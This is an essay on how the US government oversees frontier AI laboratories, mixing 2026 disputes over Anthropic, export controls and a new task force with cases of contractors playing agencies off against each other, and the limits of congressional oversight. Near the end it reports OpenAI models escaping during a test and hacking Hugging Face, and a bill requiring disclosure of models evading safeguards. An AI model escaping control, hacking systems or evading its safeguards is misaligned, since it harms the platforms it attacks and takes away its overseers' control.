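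Procedure is another difficulty, because the act calls for public notice and comment when the government identifies an emerging technology to control, but Lutnick used a private letter. Companies have less room to sue than they would over most regulations, since the act exempts decisions under it from the usual statute on judicial review. A laboratory would probably have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

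Reddie points out that open-weight models have escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are public. Under existing practice, a company that publishes its model's weights may therefore face fewer controls than one that keeps its model on its own servers and can cut off a suspicious customer.

Commerce lifted the controls before any court had ruled on them, so the legal question is still open. The letter was still effective. Anthropic could have kept the models running for Americans while contesting the restrictions on foreigners, but it would have had to immediately separate citizens from foreigners among its users, with criminal penalties for mistakes.

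### What the Super Intelligence Force can settle

By the autumn the NSA had the benchmark, Commerce had export controls, and Bessent and Cairncross had much of the influence. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Clayton, to coordinate them. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the reported charter names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Bessent as a member.

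The Force must deliver its report within 120 days, by 1 February 2027. The report's subjects include cybersecurity, biological threats, the water supply, civil liberties and the dangers of too much regulation. At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study the risks (RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026)). Sacks serves on that council and is an outside participant in the Force, so he can argue against heavy testing in both.

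The charter reportedly has the Force consider whether laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. Clayton seems to favour a tougher line than Sacks. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he said on 17 October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He was responding partly to Anthropic's AI agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act in 2023 is a precedent for requiring some reports without a new statute, though a statute would be a safer legal basis for a permanent duty.

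The Force could reduce the rivalry. Clayton already has authority over the NSA through the intelligence chain, and Michael and Hegseth can speak for the Pentagon. If they agree on one recommendation and Trump adopts it, most agencies will have a single policy to follow. However, the Hindustan Times list of members, which may be incomplete, includes neither Lutnick, who took two models off the market, nor Cairncross, who had CAISI stop publishing. If neither is a member, the Force lacks two of the officials whose actions it most needs to coordinate.

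The task force makes recommendations, so it can't change who signs export orders or who sets the NSA's threshold. Lutnick could send another letter without asking Clayton. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the task force has no lasting strategy backed by Congress's authority. Congress could pass a law assigning release decisions to one office, but the law would be much harder to change if Congress chose the wrong office.

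Meanwhile, the White House has been gaining informal influence over testing. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices (Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to*). Some people think this could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics worry that officials could soften its findings to please the industry. The public can do little to check whether this happens, because the centre still does not publish its assessments and has no permanent director to answer for them.

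## Can a laboratory play one part of the state off against another?

The Super Intelligence Force can recommend one policy for every agency, but a laboratory that loses an argument with one office can still take it to another. Taking a dispute to the part of the state most likely to side with you is called forum shopping, and American contractors did it long before there were AI laboratories. The government has since declassified records of some of those disputes, including an officer's notes of what one company told him about a rival agency.

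A laboratory has little need for allies while it stays inside its zone of discretion, where its principals cannot agree to overrule it, but it needs them when one principal can harm it alone, as the defence secretary did when he excluded Anthropic.

### Five moves and three conditions

A contractor in that position has five main moves:

- appeal over the agency's head, to the president or a more powerful department;
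- find a rival agency that will buy the same work;
- enlist a congressional committee, which can supply money and question officials;
- sue;
- favour the overseer it prefers, with information, cooperation or public support.

These moves are more likely to succeed if the contractor is hard to replace. Its bargaining power depends more on its lead over the next-best product than on the quality of its own. Suppose a department values a laboratory's unrestricted model at 100 and the best rival's at 90, and would lose 6 by switching. The laboratory can insist on restrictions that reduce its model's value to the department by up to 16, because beyond that the department would do better to switch. If the rival's next model is worth 98, the limit falls to 8.

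It also helps if the contractor knows more than its overseers, who then can't easily check what it tells them. Another body also has to want what the contractor sells and have the money or legal power to get it. In a 1965 paper on spy satellites, Albert Wheelon, the CIA's head of science and technology, argued that it was unreasonable to expect aerospace companies to give their best work to an agency with a few million dollars when another had half a billion to spend.

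### Appealing over the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran American nuclear weapons research, had one bomb-design laboratory, Los Alamos in New Mexico. The physicist Edward Teller thought Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly and wanted a second laboratory to compete with it. The commissioners resisted, so Teller went to the Defense Department and to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Air Force backed the idea late that year. By the end of March 1952 Teller had so many allies that the commission decided it had to give in. The new laboratory opened on 2 September at Livermore, California, as a branch of the University of California's Radiation Laboratory, according to an anniversary history by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022).

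Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, called the traditional account, in which forum shopping wins a clear victory, "partisan, highly colored, and incomplete". Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory, obtained a disused naval air station at Livermore in 1950 for a giant particle accelerator. The university would not support what was really a production plant, so he persuaded Standard Oil to form a company to build it. A team under Herbert York and Hugh Bradner then used the site to prepare an instrument for a nuclear test in May 1951, and the experiment worked.

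The accelerator lost its main purpose when prospectors found plentiful uranium in Colorado, but the site and the team remained. Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, and Robert Oppenheimer, its most prominent scientific adviser, later testified that they had changed their minds about a second laboratory partly because these young physicists could staff an existing facility. Teller's allies pressed the commission to approve the laboratory, and Lawrence and York had made it easier for the commission to yield.

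Los Alamos moved faster than Teller had feared. It exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, before Livermore had tested anything. But it now had a competitor, and the AEC could compare two designs, whereas before it had to rely on one laboratory's judgment.

### What the weapons laboratories knew

Twenty-five years later both laboratories wanted to stop President Carter's effort to negotiate a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Their directors, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore, argued that the country could not be sure its weapons would work if it never tested them.

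The two directors had a strong ally in the Joint Chiefs, who told the defence secretary in March 1977 that a test ban was not in the country's interest at that time, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). The U.S. Senate (1977) listed both directors as witnesses at its hearings on a ban, held between July and September. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, and Paul Warnke, the head of the arms control agency, took the other side. They wrote to Carter in July 1978 that a ban was central to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

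On 20 May 1978 Carter decided to seek a five-year ban. The Federation of American Scientists supported him and disputed the laboratory leaders' claim that the country had to keep the weapons laboratories open indefinitely. By the autumn the United States was seeking a ban of only three years. The talks stalled, and Carter left office without a treaty.

Agnew later claimed that he and Batzel had changed Carter's mind in a meeting. He may have been right, but he was not a neutral judge, and there were other reasons the test ban failed. In *Banning nuclear tests*, Kincade pointed to doubts about whether the Senate would ratify a treaty, lobbying by opponents, and a shift in the debate from catching Soviet cheating to the reliability of American weapons. The shift to reliability suited the laboratories, because they knew far more about ageing warheads than the State Department did.

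Carter could not easily separate the directors' expert judgement from their interest in continuing the tests. But that August Norris Bradbury, who had run Los Alamos for 25 years, wrote to him with the weapons scientists Carson Mark and Richard Garwin that the country could keep its warheads reliable without nuclear tests. A contractor's advantage in knowledge is smaller when its former employees are willing to contradict it. By the time the United States signed a comprehensive ban in 1996, President Clinton had backed a large programme at the laboratories for checking weapons without exploding them, which gave the laboratories much less reason to object.

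### The aircraft Dick Cheney could not cancel

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Bell Helicopter and Boeing were developing it, mainly for the Marine Corps, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney removed its future funding in April 1989. The estimated cost per aircraft had risen from $24 million in 1986 to $35 million, and the planned number had fallen from 923 to 602, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *V-22 Osprey*.

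Congress approved $255 million to continue the research, and that December Cheney told the Navy to stop work anyway, as the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Is Told to Stop Work on Plane Congress Wants* reported. The contractors, an auto workers' union, and technology enthusiasts had joined the Tilt Rotor Technology Coalition. The Los Angeles Times' *Cutbacks, Cancellation Possible for Osprey* describes how the coalition's allies in Congress, several of them former Marines, voted the money every year. When Cheney refused to spend it, they protested and voted it again. Some accused him of breaking the law. He replied that building and testing the aircraft would cost more than they had provided.

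Two V-22 prototypes crashed, one in June 1991 and another in July 1992 that killed seven people. Even so, the Navy agreed in October 1992 to continue, replacing the old contract with one for a cheaper and lighter version, according to a chronology in the Los Angeles Times (1997). The decision came weeks before a presidential election, which may have made a compromise more attractive. Tracy (1992), a Marine officer, concluded in *The V-22 Controversy* that "in the end all sides appear to have won".

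The contractors won because their customer was divided. Cheney ran the Defense Department, but the Marines inside it ranked the Osprey among their highest aviation priorities, and Congress controlled the money. Cheney could delay the programme while he was in office, but this gained him little because he couldn't spend its funds on something he preferred without Congress's consent.

### Itek leaves the CIA

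A contractor can also switch sponsors, as the Massachusetts company Itek did in 1965. Itek made the cameras for CORONA, the first successful American spy satellite. The CIA managed CORONA's cameras, but the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), a secret organisation set up in 1961, was supposed to run the whole satellite programme. The CIA suspected the NRO's director, Brockway McMillan, who was also under secretary of the Air Force, of trying to force the CIA out of the satellite business.

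For several months in 1964, Itek knew more about two secret projects than either of the agencies paying for them. The CIA had begun work with Itek early that year on a replacement camera, under a project called FULCRUM. *Civilians, Spies, and Blue Suits* (Richelson 2003) recounts that McMillan discovered the project only in June. McMillan's organisation had itself been paying Itek and Eastman Kodak for rival designs since autumn 1963, which the CIA learned informally in August. According to a history by the National Reconnaissance Office, Wheelon complained that it was "shameful to learn about it from private industry".

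Itek and the CIA broke over how far the FULCRUM camera should swing. The CIA wanted it to scan 120 degrees, almost from horizon to horizon. Itek had proposed that angle itself but had come to think it would ruin the design, because pictures get worse as the camera tilts away from the ground directly below. A few days before an expert panel met to review FULCRUM, CIA officials told Itek's programme manager that the subject was inappropriate for the briefing. On 24 February 1965, the day after the briefing, Itek's managers decided they could not keep their "technical integrity" and pulled out of a job four times the size of their CORONA work.

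Walter Levison, an Itek executive, telephoned Colonel Paul Worthman of McMillan's staff that afternoon, while Itek's president was still trying to reach the head of the CIA. Levison asked for secrecy and for advice on breaking the news. He later told Worthman that Itek could not survive under the "domination of the CIA", Worthman recorded the next day in *Itek Discussions with Dr. McMillan and Mr. Land* (1965). Worthman congratulated him on "a brave and honorable action".

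CIA officials suspected that McMillan or an ally had promised Itek another contract. McMillan and Levison both denied it, and Worthman's notes support them. According to the notes, McMillan reminded Levison that he preferred Kodak's design, and Levison said Itek had made its decision knowing it would lose satellite work for some time. Worthman was on the side that gained most from Itek's exit, but he wrote the notes for his own files and had little reason to invent a detail that made the move look unprofitable. After Itek had left, McMillan did give it the rival project that Kodak had been working on.

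Itek's new customer could not protect it for long. The CIA sent three men to Itek to seize its FULCRUM records and models, and moved the work to another company, Perkin-Elmer. In August 1965 the Pentagon and the CIA signed an agreement that gave the CIA the camera for the next wide-area satellite. Cyrus Vance, then the deputy defence secretary, had already fired McMillan. Perkin-Elmer won the competition to build the camera, probably because it covered the wide angle that Itek had objected to. Itek had been right about the optics, as the satellite, HEXAGON, used only about half that angle most of the time because the pictures were poor at the edges.

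The feud also caused problems for contractors who had not changed sides. McMillan complained that the CIA had told Lockheed, which assembled the CORONA system, not to communicate with him. He later alleged that a CIA employee had told Lockheed's staff not to sign an essential contract.

### Suing until the customer gives up

In October 2019 the Pentagon awarded Microsoft the JEDI contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, to provide cloud computing for the armed forces. Amazon, the expected winner, sued, claiming that officials had made mistakes in judging the bids and that President Trump's dislike of its founder, Jeff Bezos, had influenced the result, as CRN's *Pentagon Shelves JEDI Cloud Contract Won By Microsoft And Appealed By AWS* reported.

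Amazon never had to prove either claim. In February 2020 the Court of Federal Claims stopped work on the contract. The Pentagon reviewed the bids and chose Microsoft again that September, but still could not start work, according to MeriTalk. In early 2021 officials said they might scrap the contract if the court refused to dismiss Amazon's case, according to Fortune (2021). The court refused that spring, and on 6 July the Pentagon cancelled JEDI. The department blamed changing requirements and advances in the industry, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. It planned to split the work among several suppliers and said it then considered only Microsoft and Amazon capable of doing it.

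The lawsuits had already delayed the programme by more than a year, and Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft, Amazon to Split Contract as $10 Billion Deal Canceled* reported that litigation could last another year or more. Amazon could wait because its other business carried on, but the Pentagon could not because it needed the computing.

### What decided the five cases

| Case | Main move | Hard to replace? | Knew more than its overseers? | Who else wanted its work? | Result |
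|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore, 1951–52 | Appeal over the AEC | No, Los Alamos already designed bombs | A little | Air Force, Joint Committee | New laboratory |
| Test ban, 1977–78 | Lobbying the president and Congress | Yes | Yes, but retired scientists disagreed | Joint Chiefs | No treaty |
| V-22, 1989–92 | Enlisting Congress | Yes, no rival aircraft of its kind | A little | Marines, Congress | Cheaper version survived |
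| Itek, 1965 | Switching to a rival agency | No, Perkin-Elmer was in reserve | Yes | NRO | Lost the main contract |
| JEDI, 2019–21 | Suing | Yes, one of two capable firms | No | Nobody needed to | Contract cancelled, work split |

All five contractors had some advantage, but in the four successes someone could also obstruct the contractor's opponents. Congress could keep funding the Osprey, a judge could freeze JEDI, and the Joint Chiefs could make it harder for the Senate to ratify a test ban. In the fifth case, McMillan wanted Itek's work but could not stop the CIA from hiring another contractor, and he lost his job before he could win the larger fight.

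### Anthropic had the customers but not the protection

In early 2026 the Pentagon could easily have replaced Anthropic for most work, because three other leading laboratories had similar agreements. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it became hard to replace for finding software flaws. The White House courted Anthropic over Mythos while the Pentagon kept the company out of its contracts.

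The Pentagon had no reason to soften its position, because it objected to Anthropic's terms for military use and the NSA's interest in a cyber model did not change those terms. The NSA could use Anthropic's model, but it could not remove the designation or, in June, stop the Commerce Department from cutting off some NSA staff. Anthropic had a customer inside the Defense Department, as Bell and Boeing had with the Marines, but Congress did not vote it money every year as it had for them.

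Anthropic's knowledge of its own model also worked against it. The Pentagon cannot see everything that goes into training Claude, so it has to trust the company to some extent. The D.C. Circuit treated this as a danger. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push altered updates to it. Presidents listened to the weapons laboratories because of their expertise, but a judge reviewing a security decision may see the same kind of expertise as a means of sabotage.

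Suing worked less well for Anthropic than for Amazon. Amazon's lawsuit hurt the Pentagon by stopping a purchase it wanted to make. The Pentagon could still buy other models during Anthropic's lawsuits, so the delay hurt Anthropic instead. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observed that because the government had used two laws, it "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved. A defence contractor that uses Claude on Pentagon work could now be in breach of its contract, whatever the California court decided about the other designation.

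A laboratory's supporters in government can also find it hard to speak for the whole government. In early September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, repeated on X that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spoken publicly about the company the day before. Michael's post was a reminder to defence contractors that a friendlier tone elsewhere in government would not change what they were allowed to use.

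Other companies chose less risky moves. OpenAI backed CAISI, the overseer it preferred, as the government's main tester, and there was little sign that this hurt the company. It didn't gain much either, since the White House kept CAISI's assessments out of public view. The most successful move of the year may have been the calls that technology leaders reportedly made to Trump in May, before he refused to sign the first draft of his testing order. They were asking one person not to act, which is easier than getting several offices to reverse a decision. Companies can also use the same channels against each other. Amazon's warning about a jailbreak in an Anthropic model went to the Treasury and led to an order from Commerce.

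### The price of making an enemy

None of the older contractors faced anything like Hegseth's attempt to forbid every military supplier from doing business with Anthropic. Itek lost the next project from its best customer. Amazon went on selling to the government while it sued. Bell and Boeing would have received cancellation fees if Cheney had won. Anthropic was labeled a supply-chain risk, and Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government more often gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states.

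Anthropic estimates its losses in the billions, though no court has awarded it anything. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, more than any company had ever raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The shares closed that day at $97.17, above their offer price of $83 but below their opening price of $111.50. They fell further before trading began the next morning, the day of Michael's interview with CNBC, according to Freedom Bunker. Most of the fall from the opening price therefore came before he spoke.

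A laboratory can survive a fight with the Pentagon if most of its money comes from elsewhere. One that depended mainly on government contracts would probably have to give in or go out of business. The threat of punishment is also aimed at other laboratories. If punishing one company makes three others more accommodating, the Pentagon may gain more than it loses by giving up that company's models.

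Some penalties are still legitimate. Officials have good reason to discourage a contractor from going to a friendlier agency after every disagreement, because that makes the whole government harder to manage.

### When the state plays the laboratories off

Officials can also use competition among contractors. The Pentagon already had Anthropic's replacements under contract when the talks broke down, and OpenAI's new deal, announced the same day, covered classified work.

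Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The Pentagon seemed to have accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had refused Anthropic, but the terms probably differed in who would decide doubtful cases. Altman said the department already reflected those principles in law and policy, whereas Amodei wanted limits that would apply even where the law set none. A customer with two suppliers can choose the one whose limits restrict it less.

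The CIA had prepared for the same problem cheaply by keeping Perkin-Elmer under contract as a backup from June 1964. John McMahon, who handled FULCRUM's contracts, recalled splitting an extra million dollars by giving $950,000 to Itek and $50,000 to Perkin-Elmer. When Itek walked out, Perkin-Elmer already knew something about the job, though it had a lot of time to make up.

Replacing an AI laboratory is easier in some ways, because an office can often send the same question to a different model, but harder where the military has built a model into its systems and trained people to use it. Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to make the change. When asked in November whether the department still used Claude, Michael said "not for sort of war activities" and not for the things Anthropic refused to do, which did not rule out other uses.

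The CIA could also take Itek's notebooks and models with it. The Pentagon can keep a copy of Claude running on its own systems for a while, but it doesn't get the people who would build the next version. If Anthropic or any other laboratory pulls well ahead of its rivals, the department will give up more each time it switches to another one.

The threat to replace a laboratory also works only if officials have several to choose from. A merger like the one Aschenbrenner expected would leave them with a single laboratory, just as the Atomic Energy Commission relied on one before Livermore opened.

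## What can Congress and the courts see, and what can they stop?

Officials who can choose between laboratories have some power over each of them. Congress and the courts also need power over the officials, but they may not know that a secret project exists.

Suppose the Pentagon and the NSA secretly hire a laboratory to train a model that breaks into foreign computer networks. Congress must fund the work, several laws require officials to tell some of its members about it, and its committees can demand documents and testimony. Most of these checks depend on someone in the executive branch being honest with Congress.

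### Voting money in secret

The Constitution allows the government to spend only money that Congress has appropriated, so even the most secret programme needs a vote. The details go into a classified annex to the annual defence and intelligence bills. The committees that write the annex can refuse money or attach conditions to it. Other members may read the annex in a secure room, but many vote without doing so.

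The public sees little more than a total for classified spending. For fiscal 2027, Republicans on the Senate's defence spending panel proposed adding $3.7 billion to the budget for launching national security satellites. Of that, $2.1 billion was a "classified adjustment", according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. A secret AI contract could be funded through a budget line like that one.

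Refusing to fund a project is a strong tool because one chamber can do it without the president's signature. It works less well against AI laboratories than against aircraft makers. The Osprey aircraft depended on public money, whereas Anthropic has raised far more from investors than the Pentagon ever agreed to pay it. If Congress cut off funding for a laboratory's contract, the laboratory would still have its model. The military might also pay for a few more months of access from a research account that Congress had already funded.

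### Notices that reach only eight people

Special access programmes are secret Pentagon programmes with tighter access rules than their classification alone would require. Under 10 U.S.C. 119, which dates from 1987, the defence secretary must report on them by 1 March every year to the Armed Services committees and the defence spending subcommittees of both chambers. The report must briefly describe each programme, list its main milestones and give its past and expected costs. The department must also tell these four panels about any new programme and must normally wait 30 days before starting it.

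The secretary can leave information out of a report if he decides that including it would harm national security. He must then give that information and his reasons to the chairman and senior minority member of each panel, so only eight people in Congress are sure to receive it.

A laboratory's work could also fall outside the law if it were done under an ordinary classified contract, because the law covers only programmes that the department has designated as special access. A report could meet the law's requirements without explaining what a model can do, since they mainly concern cost and progress.

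A different law, 50 U.S.C. 3093, governs covert action, meaning attempts to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The president must approve each operation in writing and must normally tell the two intelligence committees before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances he can limit the notice to another group of eight: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. He then has 180 days to inform the other committee members or explain why he still can't.

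Training a model in secret is not covert action, because it doesn't influence anything abroad. Using the model to sabotage a foreign power grid might be, unless the military does it. In 2018 Congress classed secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity, which the covert-action law exempts. The Pentagon reports the sensitive ones to the defence committees within 48 hours of carrying them out. The NSA's director also runs Cyber Command, so the same officer could use the same model under either set of rules, and the choice would affect which members of Congress hear about it.

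Keeping the list short is reasonable, because every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and a leak can get people killed. Both groups of eight also include members of the minority party. But members who receive such a notice usually can't discuss it with colleagues or most of their staff. In 2003, after a similarly restricted briefing on the NSA's warrantless wiretapping, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without advice. A senator would probably find it even harder to evaluate a frontier model alone.

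### Can a contractor answer a subpoena?

Committees can ask the laboratory for information instead of the government, but Trump made this harder with an order he signed on 20 November 2026, less than three weeks after Democrats won both chambers. Executive Order 14438 requires federal contractors to consult the White House before answering Congress and to withhold any communications the White House considers privileged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). Contractors must also report pending requests immediately. Agencies must consider cancelling the contracts of companies that don't comply, or barring them from government work, according to Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026).

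The White House argues that some congressional leaders harass private companies to get at confidential government information. Presidents of both parties have claimed executive privilege to keep their deliberations confidential, and the privilege would mean little if Congress could get the same papers from a supplier. But the order lets the White House decide what counts as privileged, and the order can't cancel a subpoena. A laboratory caught between the two must risk either contempt of Congress by obeying the White House or its contracts by obeying Congress.

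AT&T was once in nearly the same position. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed it for letters in which the FBI had asked for help with wiretaps that no judge had approved. AT&T was willing to hand them over, so the Justice Department sued to stop it. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to rule for either side and told the two branches to negotiate. When the talks failed, the court worked out a compromise that let the subcommittee's staff inspect a sample of the documents. So a judge may give a committee part of what it asks for, after a long delay.

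Committees have a harder time getting officials to testify. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021, after the administration had changed. Congress can also ask the Justice Department to prosecute someone for contempt, but the department answers to the president. In November Will Scharf, the current White House counsel, told agencies to get his office's approval before agreeing to appear before Congress, the Los Angeles Times reported.

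The Senate can also question officials when the president nominates them. Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* (2026) noted that Democrats will be able to hold up his senior appointments from January. Senators can demand promises about secret AI work in return for a vote, but they can do little to enforce those promises afterward, since Congress can remove an official only by impeachment. The president can also fill a vacancy with an acting official for months, or give the work to White House advisers, many of whom don't need the Senate's approval.

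### More committees, less influence

Congress makes its own oversight harder by dividing it among many committees. The 9/11 Commission urged Congress to put homeland security under one committee in each chamber, but 108 committees and subcommittees ended up overseeing the new Department of Homeland Security.

In *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) examined whether extra committees increase or reduce Congress's influence over agencies. They tried to survey every federal executive who ran or administered a programme, 6,690 in all, about the Congress of 2007 to 2009, when Democrats controlled both chambers and George W. Bush was president. A third of the executives, 2,225 people from 128 agencies and bureaus, answered at least some questions.

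Each executive rated how much influence the White House and congressional committees had over policy at the agency. The score was the White House's rating minus the committees' rating, so it ranged from −4, if Congress dominated completely, to +4, if the White House did. The executives also estimated how many committees actively oversaw the agency, using six bands from none to nine or more.

Across 95 agencies, each step up in the number of active committees, such as from one or two to three or four, was associated with a 0.22-point shift in relative influence towards the White House, nearly a third of a standard deviation. Agencies with nine or more active committees scored about one point further towards the White House than agencies with none. That is equivalent to Congress dropping from "a good bit" of influence to "some" while the White House stayed at "a good bit". The pattern held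 after controlling for the agency's ideology, the range of its work and its importance to Bush's agenda. Among executives in the same agency, it was much weaker, at 0.07 to 0.09 points per step.

These are officials' impressions from one Congress, and the margin of error on the 0.22 is wide. Cause and effect could also run the other way, if White House dominance of an agency leads more committees to oversee it. Clinton and colleagues checked and found that executives who reported growing White House involvement did not report more committees. They couldn't establish why extra committees weaken Congress. Their limited evidence pointed to the number of committees rather than the political distance between them, which fits Gailmard's argument that overseers leave the work to each other.

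A Republican president will soon face Democratic majorities in both chambers, as in the study. Oversight of the imaginary NSA project would be split among at least six committees, each seeing only its own part. Armed Services and Appropriations in each chamber would cover the Pentagon's contract, and the two intelligence committees would cover the NSA. If Commerce wanted to test the model or restrict its export, four more committees would have a claim to oversight.

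Congress has already had trouble with AI bills that fall under several committees. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They split it up because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Eleven of the pieces cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

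A single committee for AI would be the obvious remedy, and Congress once had one for atomic energy. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, has not ruled out a select panel. But some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Committee chairmen gain from the current arrangement even if Congress as a whole loses. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI, but he lost the Democratic leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position.

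### Watchdogs the president can dismiss

In the survey, executives at independent commissions put the White House's lead over Congress about 0.8 points lower than executives at otherwise similar agencies did. That difference is bigger than three extra steps in the number of committees would make. One likely reason for the lower rating is that the president could not easily dismiss the commissioners.

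Congress had allowed the president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court removed that protection, ruling 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that it violated the Constitution. The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the officials who use it must answer to him. The dissenters replied that independent agencies went back to 1887, and that the Constitution never mentions dismissal.

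On the same day, the Court made an exception for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". Protections like the FTC's at dozens of other commissions are now legally vulnerable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court left open whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers appointed by a department head.

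If Congress created an independent commission to inspect frontier models, the president could therefore probably dismiss its members. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require the commission to have a minimum number of members present to make decisions, or a majority large enough to need at least one vote from the minority party. Such rules could stop the president's appointees from acting alone, but they could not make the commission investigate a project that the president wanted it to ignore.

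Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, already had weaker protection. A president could dismiss one at any time if he gave Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without doing either. Judge Ana Reyes ruled that September that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the eight who had sued, because he could have given notice and dismissed them again. The reasoning in *Slaughter*, which did not deal with inspectors general, also gives a president an argument against the notice rule.

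The defence secretary can also cite national security to forbid the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans. The inspector general must then tell several congressional committees within 30 days, so they would at least know where to look.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, is better protected because the president can't dismiss its head on his own. But *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points out that Trump's June order on frontier models gives the GAO no role and requires no unclassified summary for Congress. The GAO keeps its general power to audit, but it cannot sue for records about activities the president designates as foreign intelligence. The intelligence committees can still ask the NSA for its test results.

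### What Congress did about AI in 2025 and 2026

Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* reports that by August 2026 the Congress elected in 2024 had passed one law specifically on AI, which makes it a crime to share AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped onto the open internet during an internal test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, Axios reported. He and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then proposed making the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

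Meanwhile, Senate negotiators were discussing a broader bill. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, reported that under the bill the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and could send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators also considered how a company could go to federal court if the government tried to block a model. Those provisions would have created a procedure to replace improvised orders like the one Commerce sent Anthropic in June. Trump said existing powers were enough, which suggested he would not sign the bill.

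The proposal that applies most directly to a contracted AI project is S. 5601, which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed on 29 September. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill covers companies that hold or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did.

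These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who can reach their model weights, and disclose thefts, sabotage and cases where a model evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions. They would report national security incidents within 72 hours, and material flaws or worrying behaviour within seven days of recognising them. Every 90 days they would certify that their information was still complete (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

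The defence secretary would have seven days to pass the 72-hour notices on to the Armed Services committees, so Congress could learn about the theft of a model up to ten days after the laboratory discovered it. But the reports would reach Congress through the Pentagon. Like the law on special access programmes, the bill may fail if the people hiding something are in the secretary's office. In the autumn it was still waiting in the Senate Armed Services Committee.

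The FRONTIER Act, the catastrophic-risk part of the Obernolte and Trahan package, would apply whether or not a developer sells to the government. Developers would publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside verification. After the election Trahan began rewriting it to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite.

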